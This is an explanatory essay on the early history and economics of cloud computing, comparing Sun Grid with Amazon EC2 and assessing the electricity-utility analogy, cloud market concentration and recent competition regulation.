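Companies that would not trust strangers' PCs with their data could still rent computers from a firm that owned the machines. Sun Microsystems, a server maker, opened Sun Grid to the public in March 2006, and Amazon opened a trial of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) that August. Sun had announced its service almost two years before Amazon and knew far more about selling computers to businesses. But Amazon charged about a tenth as much per hour and let customers run almost any kind of server, including a website, while Sun offered only batch jobs.

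### A dollar an hour

In September 2004, Sun set its price at $1 per processor-hour, sold in packs of hours. Its announcement, *Industry's First Pay-for-Use Computing Grid* (2004), said that buying computing would be as easy as buying phone service, power or water. Sun aimed the service first at simulations, modelling and rendering.

Large computer companies already sold what they called utility computing. IBM had been advertising "on demand" computing since 2002, and Hewlett-Packard had its Utility Data Center, which moved a company's servers and storage between tasks. Large organisations bought these products by negotiating contracts with a sales team. Intel had tried selling computing time in 2000 and 2001, but Armbrust and colleagues note that its customers also had to negotiate a contract and couldn't rent by the hour. Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's president, later mocked the older kind of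 "on demand" for its "custom financing contracts" and its sales rep "in a crisp blue suit".

Sun's own service began in much the same way. In November 2004, the company said it had committed more than 6,000 processors to early demand from large financial firms (Singer, 2004, *Sun Lights Up $1 Grid*). Sun had planned to open a public website in early 2005 but put it off until as late as July because big customers had taken the machines (IT World Canada, 2005).

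In October 2005, a news report ran under the headline "Sun's grid: lights on, no customers". More than a year after the announcement, Sun had not revealed a single customer. Aisling MacRunnels, Sun's director for utility computing, admitted that the work had been "harder than we anticipated". She then told InternetNews that Sun did have customers, in finance and in oil and gas. She said they paid the $1 rate but had committed to volume contracts, and wanted full use of their processors rather than "dialing up and down within minutes". Sun said thousands more were waiting for the public launch.

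Both accounts can be true, since a company may have customers without naming them. According to Network Computing, Sun had named at least one by the time of the public launch, the financial software firm CDO2. MacRunnels said that some businesses had used millions of processor hours, which would have brought in millions of dollars. But customers who sign up for a fixed volume and keep the machines busy are buying ordinary outsourcing at a published price, so their contracts show that Sun could sell computing but are little evidence that anyone wanted it by the hour.

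The public service finally opened on 22 March 2006, only in the United States, with about 5,000 processors in three data centres, as Burt (2006), in *Sun Grid Open for Business*, reported. Even if Sun had sold every hour of every processor for a year, it would have earned

5,000 processors × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $44 million

This was a small business for a company of Sun's size, and the real figure must have been much lower. Artima, reporting from a Sun conference in 2007, wrote that the service "got off to a slow start". In March 2007 Sun changed direction and began to offer a catalogue of ready-to-use scientific and technical programs, still at $1 an hour (Needle, 2007, *Sun Wants Grid to Become an ‘Application Jukebox’*). Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and dropped Sun's plans for a public cloud.

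### The two services compared

Amazon had started renting out storage, under the name S3, in the same month that Sun Grid opened. EC2 followed five months later. Jeff Barr, who promoted Amazon's services to programmers, announced it in a blog post, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, the division that sells computing.)

| | Sun Grid, March 2006 | Amazon, August 2006 |
|---|---|---|
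| Price of computing | $1 per processor-hour | $0.10 per hour for a virtual machine about as fast as one 1.7 GHz processor |
| Sign-up | A browser and a credit card, then a day's wait for approval | An Amazon Web Services account, with limited places during the trial |
| What customers could run | Batch jobs, on Sun's Solaris operating system | Any Linux server, including websites and databases |
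| Storage near the processors | Not yet in the United States | S3, with a fast and free connection |
| Size limit | About 5,000 processors for everyone | 20 machines per customer, or more by arrangement |
| Intended customers | Large companies first, then small firms and individuals | Programmers and start-ups |

The prices are not exactly comparable, because Sun's processors were probably faster than Amazon's virtual ones, but they weren't ten times faster. The price difference mattered most for a machine that had to stay on. A website needs a server day and night, which is 720 hours in a 30-day month. Amazon charged $72 for that. Sun didn't allow this use, but at its rate it would have cost $720.

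EC2 was also much cheaper for occasional users. In the launch post, Barr quoted a researcher who analysed brain scans and needed 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Twenty machines for two hours cost $4 on EC2, while 40 processor-hours cost $40 on Sun Grid. Both sums are small for a laboratory, so price alone may not have determined which service such customers chose. Sun's restriction to batch jobs probably mattered more, because it excluded every business that wanted to serve web pages, and those businesses needed the most hours.

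Sun and Amazon also differed in storage. A customer could keep data in S3 and process it on EC2 without paying to move it between them, which largely avoided the network costs that Jim Gray had warned about. Sun had a storage service running in England and still planned to bring it to the United States. The service cost $1 per gigabyte per month, according to Network Computing's *Sun Steps Up Grid* (2006). By early 2009, Amazon charged $0.12 to $0.15.

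Amazon's customers could also write programs that started and stopped machines automatically, so a website's software could order more servers when the site became busy. Sun was still working on a release that would let a customer's data centre send its overflow to Sun Grid in a similar way.

EC2 was otherwise very basic. In AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2*, Barr recalls that it launched with one size of machine in one region. Customers lost anything on a machine's own disk when they shut it down, and Amazon didn't offer disks that kept their data until 2008. In 2009 it added tools to spread traffic across servers and to add more servers automatically. Many business customers would have considered these features essential. Amazon's early success therefore didn't depend on a finished product, and programmers used to fixing things themselves seem to have accepted the gaps.

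In *On the Grid*, published in 2006, Schwartz predicted that a "long tail" of small users with specialised needs would soon buy most of the computing power sold over the internet. He described one customer whose budget of about $10,000 a quarter would keep fewer than five processors running continuously at Sun's price, or about 46 virtual machines at Amazon's. Sun had identified a promising market, but its service was expensive and did only part of what small firms needed.

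Sun also had a reason to keep the service small, because a successful rental service could have reduced its equipment sales. Amazon didn't sell servers, so it had no such sales to lose. Tech Monitor thought that Sun did not really want to operate grids and had built this one to show customers what its servers, storage and software could do. According to eWeek's *Sun Modifies Grid to Ease Utility Computing Transition*, MacRunnels said customers needed to make a "huge cultural change" before they would rent, and Sun offered them a ready-made rack of grid servers to install on their own premises in the meantime. There is no direct evidence that Sun held back its grid to protect its main business, but its priorities are consistent with that.

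### Where Amazon's service came from

According to TechCrunch's *How Amazon EC2 grew from a notion into a foundational element*, Amazon began in about 2000 to build shared services for its own programmers, so that each team did not have to set up its own computing, storage and databases. Executives began to develop the idea of selling these services at a 2003 meeting at the house of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

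Benjamin Black, who then ran a website engineering team at Amazon, gives a more detailed account of EC2's origins in Network World's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die*. In 2003 Amazon was growing faster than its computer systems could easily handle, so Chris Pinkham asked Black to think about how they could expand more efficiently. He and Pinkham worked out a way to separate applications from the machines that ran them, and realised that other companies might pay for the same thing. Bezos approved their proposal. Black remembers that Bezos wanted to give anyone, including students in a dorm room, the tools to start a company.

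In an AWS blog post, Barr describes a day-long meeting with Andy Jassy, who went on to lead AWS, and several others. They drew up a long list of ideas that developed into EC2, S3 and other services. Jassy later showed him a proposal for something called the Amazon Execution Service and asked whether programmers would pay for it. Barr said yes, because he had rented space for servers in commercial data centres and disliked the long, inflexible contracts. TechCrunch reports that by December 2004 Amazon had opened an office in South Africa, Pinkham's home country, to start building EC2.

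These are memories of events many years earlier, and they don't establish who had the idea first. But in all of them, people at Amazon were planning to sell computing to outsiders from about 2003, roughly a year before Sun announced its price.

According to a popular and much simpler explanation, Amazon needed a huge number of servers for the Christmas rush and rented them out when they were idle for the rest of the year. Xconomy's *Amazon’s Top Techie, Werner Vogels* (2010) told this story, saying that excess capacity had enabled Amazon to rent to start-ups.

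People who worked on the services reject the claim that AWS was built on Amazon's spare capacity. Black calls it "totally false" and says Amazon built every part of AWS specifically for AWS. Barr had already denied that S3 used spare capacity, according to *Amazon S3 was not built on spare capacity* (2008). Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2011) that AWS would have used up the retail business's excess capacity within two months of launch.

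All three had worked for Amazon, and the company had a commercial reason to deny the story. Vogels complained in a 2010 talk, covered in ITPro's *CeBIT 2010* (2010), that many people expected Amazon to take its machines back at Christmas, a belief likely to put off customers. The more basic problem with the story is that a business renting a web server in June still needs it in December, so capacity that is free for only part of the year is a poor basis for the service. The South African office also fits badly with a plan to rent out spare capacity, because Amazon had engineers working there for well over a year before EC2 opened.

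Amazon's retail business did help in other ways. Armbrust and colleagues report Vogels as saying that Amazon first developed many AWS technologies for its own operations. Amazon already knew how to run many servers cheaply and was already buying them.

### What made the cloud possible

A few other companies could have done the same. Building and opening a very large data centre cost around $100 million, which few start-ups could afford. But Amazon, eBay, Google and Microsoft were already building them to keep up with the rapid growth of the web. They had also written the software needed to store data and run programs across thousands of machines. Armbrust and colleagues consider this experience necessary but not sufficient for becoming a cloud provider. EBay, for example, had large data centres but did not become a major cloud company.

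These data centres used cheap servers with x86 processors, the same basic design as those in ordinary PCs. Around 2011, Foster and Kesselman wrote of "the triumph of x86" over the rival designs of the early grid years. A provider could therefore fill a building with almost identical machines and still run the software that most customers wanted.

Virtual machines then let Amazon rent these servers to strangers. Amazon used Xen, a program that runs on the physical computer and divides its processor time, memory and disk space among several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A customer can have full control of one virtual machine, and install or break anything on it, without disturbing the others. An EC2 customer prepared a copy of a boot disk, which held the operating system and any other software, and stored it in S3. The customer could then start as many identical machines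 from it as needed.

Virtualization removed two of the grids' difficulties, mismatched software and the reluctance of owners to give outsiders full control of a machine. Sun's managers told Burt that security and keeping different customers apart had been among the main obstacles to opening their grid. Grid computing's founders could not have used virtualization at first because, as Foster and Kesselman point out, it was not yet a common, standard technology when their work began.

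Faster internet connections also helped, although it is harder to say how much. Home broadband let web companies offer photos and video to far more people, so they needed more servers. In *The End of Corporate Computing*, a 2005 article republished on his blog Rough Type (2015), the business writer Nicholas Carr included fibre-optic networks among the technologies that would let big data centres supply computing to other companies.

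Carr expected attitudes to be a bigger obstacle than technology, because managers were used to owning their computers. His list of possible suppliers began with IBM, HP and Sun, which had long experience of running business systems. Specialised hosting firms were second, and third were "Internet innovators like Google and even Amazon.com", whose networks could in theory have broader uses. This was a good guess a year before EC2 opened, though the word "even" suggests he found Amazon a somewhat surprising candidate.

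Carr's concern about attitudes helps explain Sun's difficulties. Schwartz admitted that it had been "tough to convince the largest enterprises" to use a public grid. These companies already had data centres and staff, so renting meant changing how they worked. A new web company had neither. When Barr announced EC2, he told readers to imagine a programmer in a dorm room who would otherwise have to run up credit card debt or remortgage a house to try out an idea. In *Amazon's new virtual computing system*, a reaction to the launch, the database specialist Brent Ozar wrote that the cost of starting an online business "just got dirt cheap". Amazon could build its service on such customers and approach large companies later.

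### Why a very large data centre is cheaper

Armbrust and colleagues argue that very large data centres were the most important condition for the cloud. They use estimates by the engineer James Hamilton, who compared a medium-sized data centre of about 1,000 servers with one of about 50,000 in 2006. Network capacity was much cheaper in the larger one, and storing a gigabyte for a month cost $0.40 instead of $2.20. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers there, compared with about 140 in the smaller one.

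From these figures they conclude that costs were five to seven times lower at very large scale. Other estimates they cite put the advantage at three to five times. Even at the lower range, a company could easily charge less than its customers would spend on their own data centres and still make a profit. Sun's 5,000 processors, spread over three sites, were much closer to Hamilton's medium size than to his large one, so Sun probably missed most of these savings.

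A large provider could also choose where to build. Electricity cost 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Idaho and 10 cents in California, and power and cooling made up about a third of a data centre's costs. Sending data down an optical fibre is cheaper than sending electricity along a power line, which is one reason Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all built in the small town of Quincy, Washington, where costs were low.

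Sharing machines among many customers also saved money. If one company's website is busiest at noon and another company runs its accounts at night, a provider can serve both with fewer servers than they would need separately.

The customers gained something that owners of computers had never had. Because Amazon charged the same rate however many machines a customer used, 1,000 servers for one hour cost the same as one server for 1,000 hours:

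1,000 servers × 1 hour × $0.10 = 1 server × 1,000 hours × $0.10 = $100

Peter Harkins, an engineer at *The Washington Post*, wanted to put 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents online in a more convenient form. He rented 200 machines on EC2 and finished within nine hours of the documents' release. The job took 1,407 server-hours, which cost about $141 at the basic rate. One machine would have cost the same but taken almost two months, by which time the documents would no longer have been news.

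Sun's pricing worked the same way, so in principle it offered this advantage for batch jobs too. But at Sun's rate of $1 an hour, Harkins would have paid about $1,400, and a new customer would have missed the nine-hour deadline while waiting a day for Sun's approval.

### When owning is cheaper than renting

Renting by the hour can save money even when each hour costs more than it would on a machine the customer owned. Armbrust and colleagues give the example of a website that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner has to buy enough for noon:

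- Owning: 500 servers × 24 hours = 12,000 server-hours a day
- Renting: 300 servers × 24 hours = 7,200 server-hours a day

The owner pays for 1.67 times as many hours as the website uses. Suppose that owning a server costs c dollars an hour, whether or not it is busy, and renting one costs p dollars. Renting is cheaper when

p ÷ c < peak load ÷ average load

In this example, renting saves money as long as the hourly price is less than 1.67 times the hourly cost of owning. If the website also needed 1,000 servers for a few days each December and its average stayed close to 300, renting would save money at up to 3.3 times the hourly cost of owning. Owning is cheaper when the load is steady, because the peak is then close to the average and an owner has few idle servers to pay for.

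The Berkeley report estimates that processor time costing $2 to own, including power, cooling and the building, cost $2.56 to rent from Amazon. At those costs, owning was cheaper only if the servers were busy more than 78% of the time. Hardly any company managed this, since the estimates cited in the report put average use at 5 to 20%.

But the report's formula gives a rental price of $25.60, not $2.56, and this changes the result. Renting then costs almost 13 times as much as owning, so owning is cheaper if the servers are busy more than about 8% of the time. The formula assumes that customers need two virtual machines to match one processor core. If they need only one, renting costs 6.4 times as much and the threshold is about 16%. On either assumption, the website in the example should buy its servers, because they would be busy 60% of the time.

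The correction weakens the claim that most companies could save money by moving to the cloud in 2008. Many kept their servers busy enough that owning them cost no more than renting. But the calculation leaves out staff, and hiring even one administrator for a few servers greatly increases a small firm's cost per hour. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows how many servers it will need.

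Start-ups usually didn't know how many servers they would need. In 2008 Animoto, which made videos from users' photos, released a Facebook version of its service. Demand doubled every 12 hours, and within three days the company had gone from 50 servers to 3,500, according to Armbrust and colleagues. Barr remembers a slightly slower rise, from fewer than 100 to 3,400 in a week. Either way, Animoto could not have bought machines quickly enough, because ordering and installing servers takes weeks. At $0.10 an hour each, 3,500 machines cost $350 an hour, and Animoto could stop renting them when demand fell. That many machines would have taken up about 70% of Sun's public grid.

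A company that buys too few servers can lose customers. *A View of Cloud Computing*, the journal version of the Berkeley report, mentions the social network Friendster, which many people believe lost users to Facebook and MySpace partly because its pages took up to 40 seconds to load. Buying too many servers wastes money. A company that pays $2,100 for a server meant to last three years, and gets rid of it after one, has wasted $1,400. Renting transfers most of this risk to the provider, which can find another customer for the machine. For a young company, avoiding the risk could justify paying several times what it would cost to own the server.

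### Amazon Web Services since 2015

Amazon did not report AWS's results separately until April 2015, nine years after AWS began, because the business was either too small or too secret. AWS had sales of $1.57 billion in the first quarter of that year, about 7% of Amazon's total, according to Reuters' *Amazon being Amazon* (2015). That was up from $1.05 billion in the same quarter a year earlier (Digital Commerce 360, 2015).

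| Period | AWS sales | AWS operating profit | Share of Amazon's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2015 | $1.57 billion | – | 7% |
| Full year 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 23% |

The 2025 figures come from the annual results that Amazon (2026) published in February, and the latest ones from the quarterly results that Amazon (2026) published in October. Quarterly sales have grown about 29-fold in eleven and a half years:

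(46.0 ÷ 1.566)^(1/11.5) − 1 ≈ 0.34

This is average growth of 34% a year. AWS now accounts for less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but 63% of its operating profit. EC2 had one type of machine in one region in 2006 and now has more than 1,200 types in 39 regions, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026).

AWS also sells databases, software tools and access to AI models, so these totals include much more than rented machines. AI also accounts for much of its recent growth. AWS sales rose 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, expects about 40% in each of the next two years. To meet the demand, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly for AI data centres, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).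 Over the twelve months to September, its spending on equipment and buildings exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion.

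## Did computing become a utility like electricity?

Customers came to pay for computing much as they pay for electricity, but changing computing supplier is much harder than changing electricity supplier. Nicholas Carr made the best-known modern case for the comparison in *The End of Corporate Computing* (2005), where he argued that companies would close their own data centres, as factories had once closed their own power plants.

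### From private dynamos to central stations

When companies began selling electricity around 1880, their small stations produced direct current, which could travel only about a mile. The electricity was expensive, and shops, offices and wealthy households bought it mainly for lighting. Large factories had to build their own generators. By 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and only 3,600 central stations.

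New technology then favoured large suppliers. Huge turbines made big stations more economical, alternating current carried their power over long distances, and converters let factories keep old equipment. In Chicago, Samuel Insull, a former adviser to Thomas Edison, bought up small utilities and installed 5,000-kilowatt generators. He also metered his customers and cut prices for the biggest, which helped even out demand. Utilities produced 40% of US electricity in 1907, 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930.

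Carr thought company data centres were as wasteful as private generators. A study of six such centres had found that most of their 1,000 servers used only 10 to 35% of their processing power, and companies everywhere were buying similar hardware and hiring people to do similar work. He expected large "IT utilities" to offer savings too big for even the largest companies to turn down. He said only that this would take years, so his forecast can't be checked against a specific date.

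### How Carr's forecast turned out

Carr was right that computing would move to large suppliers. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. Spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, which implies that it was a little under £4 billion that year.

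He also found a good precedent for which customers would switch first. Small printing shops bought power from central stations because they could not afford generators, and large manufacturers followed later. Similarly, start-ups rented machines from Amazon while big companies were still turning down Sun's.

Carr was less successful at naming the suppliers. Of the candidates on his list, Google and Amazon did far better than the hardware makers, the hosting firms or any unknown start-up. But he mentioned Microsoft only as a likely victim, along with Dell, Oracle and SAP. He expected the new utilities to come between these companies and their corporate customers, and to bargain hard over prices. He allowed that some of them might enter the utility business themselves, as the generator makers General Electric and Westinghouse had. Microsoft did, and by 2024 its share of the European market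 was similar to Amazon's.

Carr also thought any company would find it difficult to dominate the business "while also pursuing other business goals". But the other businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google gave them a head start over firms whose only aim was to rent out computers.

Carr's forecast that components would become cheap and interchangeable was about half right. Cloud companies did fill their buildings with nearly identical servers, but software did not become interchangeable in the same way. The CMA found that customers were unable or unwilling to give up several Microsoft products, including Windows Server and the database SQL Server. For some of these, Microsoft could charge Amazon and Google more than it charged customers of its own cloud. Its software therefore gave Microsoft power over competing cloud companies, whereas Carr had expected utilities to have power over software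 makers.

Private data centres have survived so far. Gordon Haff, a former IT industry analyst, notes that many organisations have become more careful about what they run where, although claims of a mass return from the cloud are probably exaggerated. In *What we got wrong about the cloud* (2025), Haff adds that shops and factories often need computers on site because sending all their sensor data to a distant data centre costs too much.

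Carr asked whether later generations would see private data centres as "inherently doomed". His own history of electricity suggests a milder outcome, since a fifth of American electricity still came from outside the utilities fifty years after the first central stations opened. Utilities took 23 years to go from 40% of production to 80%, and Carr's article is only 21 years old, so the shift to the cloud may have much further to go.

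### Where the comparison breaks down

Erik Brynjolfsson, Paul Hofmann and John Jordan set out the main objections in *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (2010). They accepted that large data centres saved money in much the same way as large power stations. But they thought the comparison hid several differences, most importantly that cloud services are not interchangeable.

Changing cloud provider never became as simple as changing electricity supplier. A motor runs equally well on power from any station, but a program that stores its records in a database unique to Amazon, for example, needs rewriting before it can use Microsoft's. In the 1890s, converters made it possible to connect generators of different types, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no equivalent for a customer with several cloud providers. Early projects such as Deltacloud tried to hide the differences between clouds behind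 one common set of commands. According to Haff, their developers assumed that clouds would offer fairly simple services, but the big providers produced "an astonishing array" of them. Some software does make it easier to move programs between clouds, including a product from Haff's former employer, Red Hat.

Data makes switching providers harder still. A company that changes its cloud provider may have to copy years of records, whereas a household that changes its electricity supplier has nothing to move. Distance also matters more for computing than for electricity. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres and another 20 to return, which is too slow for automated share trading, so financial firms put their computers close to the stock exchanges. But most applications can tolerate this delay, and cloud companies have reduced it by building in many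 regions, so distance has been a smaller obstacle than incompatible services.

Large companies also gain less from a supplier's scale. Intel, for example, could get most of the savings of a big data centre by building one. It was reducing its data centres from more than 100 to about 10, and it saved $95 million in 2008, when it got down to 75. About 85% of its servers did engineering calculations and were busy 90% of the time, which made them cheaper to own than to rent, even on the Berkeley report's most favourable estimate for renting. Haff made a similar argument at the time, in a 2009 article whose title denied that there would be a "Big Switch", the name of Carr's 2008 book.

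Intel is an unusually favourable example for owning computers, because few companies have so much steady work. For a small firm, the same argument favours renting. It explains why some computing stayed outside the cloud, but gives little reason to doubt that most small firms would rent.

Some of the objections from 2010 have held up less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that busy sales systems could run in the cloud, citing Apple's iTunes store, which handled about 10 million sales a day. That averages only about 116 a second, and cloud databases now handle far heavier loads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also expected severe new security problems. Haff thinks that security has become less of a worry and that customers care more about which country holds their data and whose laws apply to it.

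Critics of the utility comparison were right that computing changes much faster than electricity supply, and that companies still need skilled people to make use of it. But the contrast is partly between a young technology and a mature one. Factories first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. They took 30 to 40 years to get the full benefit because they had to redesign production around electric power. Carr had also pointed out that customers needed a lot of expertise to use electricity in its early decades.

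### The market that didn't develop

Grid researchers had expected a different kind of utility, in which many owners would compete to sell computing time. Rajkumar Buyya, of the University of Melbourne, studied several ways to run such a market, including posted prices, bargaining, tenders and auctions. In his designs, a user gave a software broker a deadline and a budget, and the broker bought time from different owners. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of computing and the user has $20. If machines cost $0.10 an hour overnight and $0.30 now, the broker can buy up to 50 hours now and the other 50 overnight:

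50 × $0.30 + 50 × $0.10 = $20

Bernardo Huberman's team at Hewlett-Packard built a working market called Tycoon, which The Economist's *Who wants to buy a computon?* (2005) describes. Each user had an account with credits and bid for time on particular processors. Tycoon then divided each processor in proportion to the bids:

a user's share = the user's bid ÷ the total of all bids

If one user bids $2 and another bids $1, the first gets two thirds of the processor. If the second user's deadline becomes earlier, that user can raise the bid to $4 and immediately get two thirds instead. Bidding let people show which of their jobs were urgent, which a fixed ranking of users could not do. It also meant that no processor sat idle because someone had reserved it and not used it.

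The team tested Tycoon on 22 servers in California and England, where it rendered several animated films, and then gave it to CERN for further tests. Huberman thought that version could handle about 500 computers and perhaps 24 users at once, far fewer than a global market would have needed. Anyone's share could also shrink whenever someone else raised a bid, which was a drawback for businesses that needed to know their servers would still be available in an hour, such as companies running websites.

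Huberman also wanted a standard unit, because computing has nothing like the kilowatt-hour. Jobs use processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity in different proportions. He proposed to combine all four into one unit, the "computon", but expected this to happen "in a different decade". It's hard to see how one number could work, because a scientific simulation may need many processors and little memory, while a large database needs the reverse. Two packages worth the same number of computons could therefore be useful to different customers. Amazon instead let customers choose from a growing range of machines.

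Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, later tried to solve the same problem by setting standards. Its Cloud Exchange offered storage and computing power. WatersTechnology's *Deutsche Börse to Launch Trading Venue for Cloud Computing* quotes a board member, Michael Osterloh, as saying that companies could trade them "in the same way as securities, energy and commodities". Buyers could choose their supplier and the country whose laws would cover their data, and suppliers could trade with one another. According to Markets Media's *Deutsche Börse Launches Venue for Trading Excess IT Capacity*, the exchange would set rules for changing provider and guaranteeing the capacity customers had bought.

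Such an exchange is useful only if buyers can move easily from one seller to another, and most cloud customers can't. By 2011 some enthusiasts imagined programs moving between clouds in response to prices that changed by the minute. Haff, who was already sceptical then, wrote in 2025 that very few programs move from one cloud to another even from month to month. One reason is the cost of moving data, since a program that would save a few cents an hour by moving may have to copy terabytes first.

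The Economist had argued that a big grid would need a market because no central planner could rank millions of jobs, and compared the attempt to the Soviet economy. This was a good reason to use prices, but it didn't show that there had to be many sellers. Amazon posted a price for each machine and let customers decide which jobs were worth it, so Amazon didn't have to rank jobs by urgency and customers didn't have to bid. Greg Papadopoulos, Sun's technology chief, came closer to the outcome when he said, exaggerating for effect, that the world would need only five "computers", meaning giant complexes of machines.

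Amazon added a limited market in December 2009, when it began selling spare capacity as "spot" machines at a price that rose and fell with demand. Customers named the most they would pay per hour, and Amazon took the machine back if the price went above that limit. Since late 2017, customers haven't needed to bid and prices have changed more gradually, but Amazon can still reclaim a machine with two minutes' notice. Spot machines suit work that can stop and restart, such as rendering or scientific batch jobs, which is much of what grids used to do. Customers who can't risk an interruption pay the posted price. Only Amazon sells the machines, so the spot market lacks the competition that Buyya and Huberman had in mind.

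### A few large sellers

The CMA published its shares of supply as ranges. They cover Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024.

| Provider | Computing, storage and networking | Tools for building and running software |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Microsoft and Amazon together had between 60 and 80% of the market for basic computing, the service closest to what the grid's founders wanted to supply. Microsoft's share had grown since 2020 and Amazon's had shrunk, so the two compete. But the CMA found that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, and expected their lead to last. A new competitor has to spend heavily on data centres and servers before it has many customers, can't recover most of that money if it fails, and has higher average costs while it is small.

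Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. This may partly reflect satisfaction, since many customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they got. But customers also described obstacles to switching. Services differ in their features and commands, staff trained on one cloud lack the skills for another, and providers charge egress fees for sending data out. At Amazon's standard rate of $0.09 per gigabyte, a company that sends 10 terabytes a month to another provider pays about $900 a month.

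The CMA did not calculate how much weak competition costs. As an illustration, it worked out that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year:

£10.5 billion − (£10.5 billion ÷ 1.05) = £0.5 billion

Carr warned in 2005 that a few companies might gain too much control, raise prices and slow innovation. Ten years later, replying to a reader who expected computing to become decentralised again, he listed customer lock-in among the advantages of big cloud companies. On this point Carr forecast better than the grid's designers, who had hoped open standards would keep the market open.

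### What regulators have done

In July 2025, the CMA's inquiry concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the regulator's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set binding rules for them. The board chose a gentler approach. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published in March, lists steps that the two companies agreed to take for British customers:

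- They waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer moves even one service to another provider. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90.
- They charge no more than cost when customers transfer data in order to use several clouds together.
- They connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

In October 2026 the CMA reported progress but wanted AWS and Microsoft to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It will review the market again in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation. The CMA is handling Microsoft's software licences in a separate case because it had seen no real improvement there. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and the final decision is due by 13 February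 2027.

The European Union went further in December 2026, when the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. They have six months to comply with rules that should make it easier to transfer data, change provider or use several at once, according to Kitson's *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (2026). Neither service had met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission acted because they were the two largest providers in the EU and many businesses depended on them. The coming ban on switching fees is part of a separate EU law, the Data Act, which already limits what providers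 can charge for transfers.

If customers still rarely switch cloud providers once leaving is free, the differences between services probably matter more than fees. The CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat, which could weaken a barrier that regulators have found hard to remove.

Electricity regulators had an easier task. The local power network is a natural monopoly, so they could separate it from the power stations and make its owner carry every producer's electricity. Competition then worked because one station's power could replace another's. A cable between Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres does much less for customers, because a program that relies on Amazon's own services won't run on Microsoft's without changes. The comparison with electricity was a good guide to how companies would produce computing, in a few very large plants with metered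 prices, but a poor one to how easily customers could switch providers.

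## Are these errors typical of technology forecasts?

The prediction that customers would stop relying on their own computers predates grid computing. Backers of time-sharing utilities in the 1960s, the network computer in the mid-1990s and application service providers around 2000 made similar forecasts. All three fell short of expectations, but a version of each came back later.

### Three earlier forecasts

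In the 1960s, the economics favoured a computer utility. A rule of thumb called Grosch's law held that a computer's power rose with the square of its price, so a customer who spent twice as much got four times the computing. While that was true, a hundred people sharing one large machine got far more for their money than if each had bought a small one. But in 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling a minicomputer, the PDP-8, for about $18,000, when a large time-shared machine cost millions. Time-sharing companies did good business into the 1970s. Then microprocessors made small computers the cheaper way to buy computing, and in the 1980s personal computers took most of the companies' remaining customers. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour 40 years after Parkhill's book.

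In 1995 Larry Ellison, the head of the database company Oracle, began promoting the network computer, a machine with no hard disk that would cost about $500 and load its programs and files from a server. Ellison expected it to outsell the PC within a few years, and Sun and IBM built versions of it. Its backers also argued that it would save companies money, since they spent more on maintaining a PC than on buying it. But by 1997 a complete PC could cost less than $1,000, and most home connections were too slow for loading programs. Few people bought network computers. Google's Chromebook, which stores much of its user's work on remote servers, revived the idea in 2011 and sold well to schools.

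Application service providers rented out standard business software over the internet from their own data centres. Analysts predicted a market worth many billions of dollars within a few years, but one of the best-known providers, USinternetworking, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Providers typically used software written for a company's own computer room and ran a separate copy for each customer, so they saved less than they had hoped. Salesforce, founded in 1999, instead wrote one program for all its customers to share. Software rented this way later became the largest part of cloud spending.

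In all three cases, as with the grid, the forecasters had a reasonable idea of what customers would eventually want but were wrong about the product and the date. Three cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence of a general rule, though. They are easy to remember because the cloud resembles them, and the list leaves out ideas that never returned. Whether an idea "came back" is also open to interpretation. One could equally call a Chromebook a cheap laptop, since it has its own storage and costs less than many PCs.

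### What larger samples show

Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting many forecasts and scoring them all by the same rule. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. They checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

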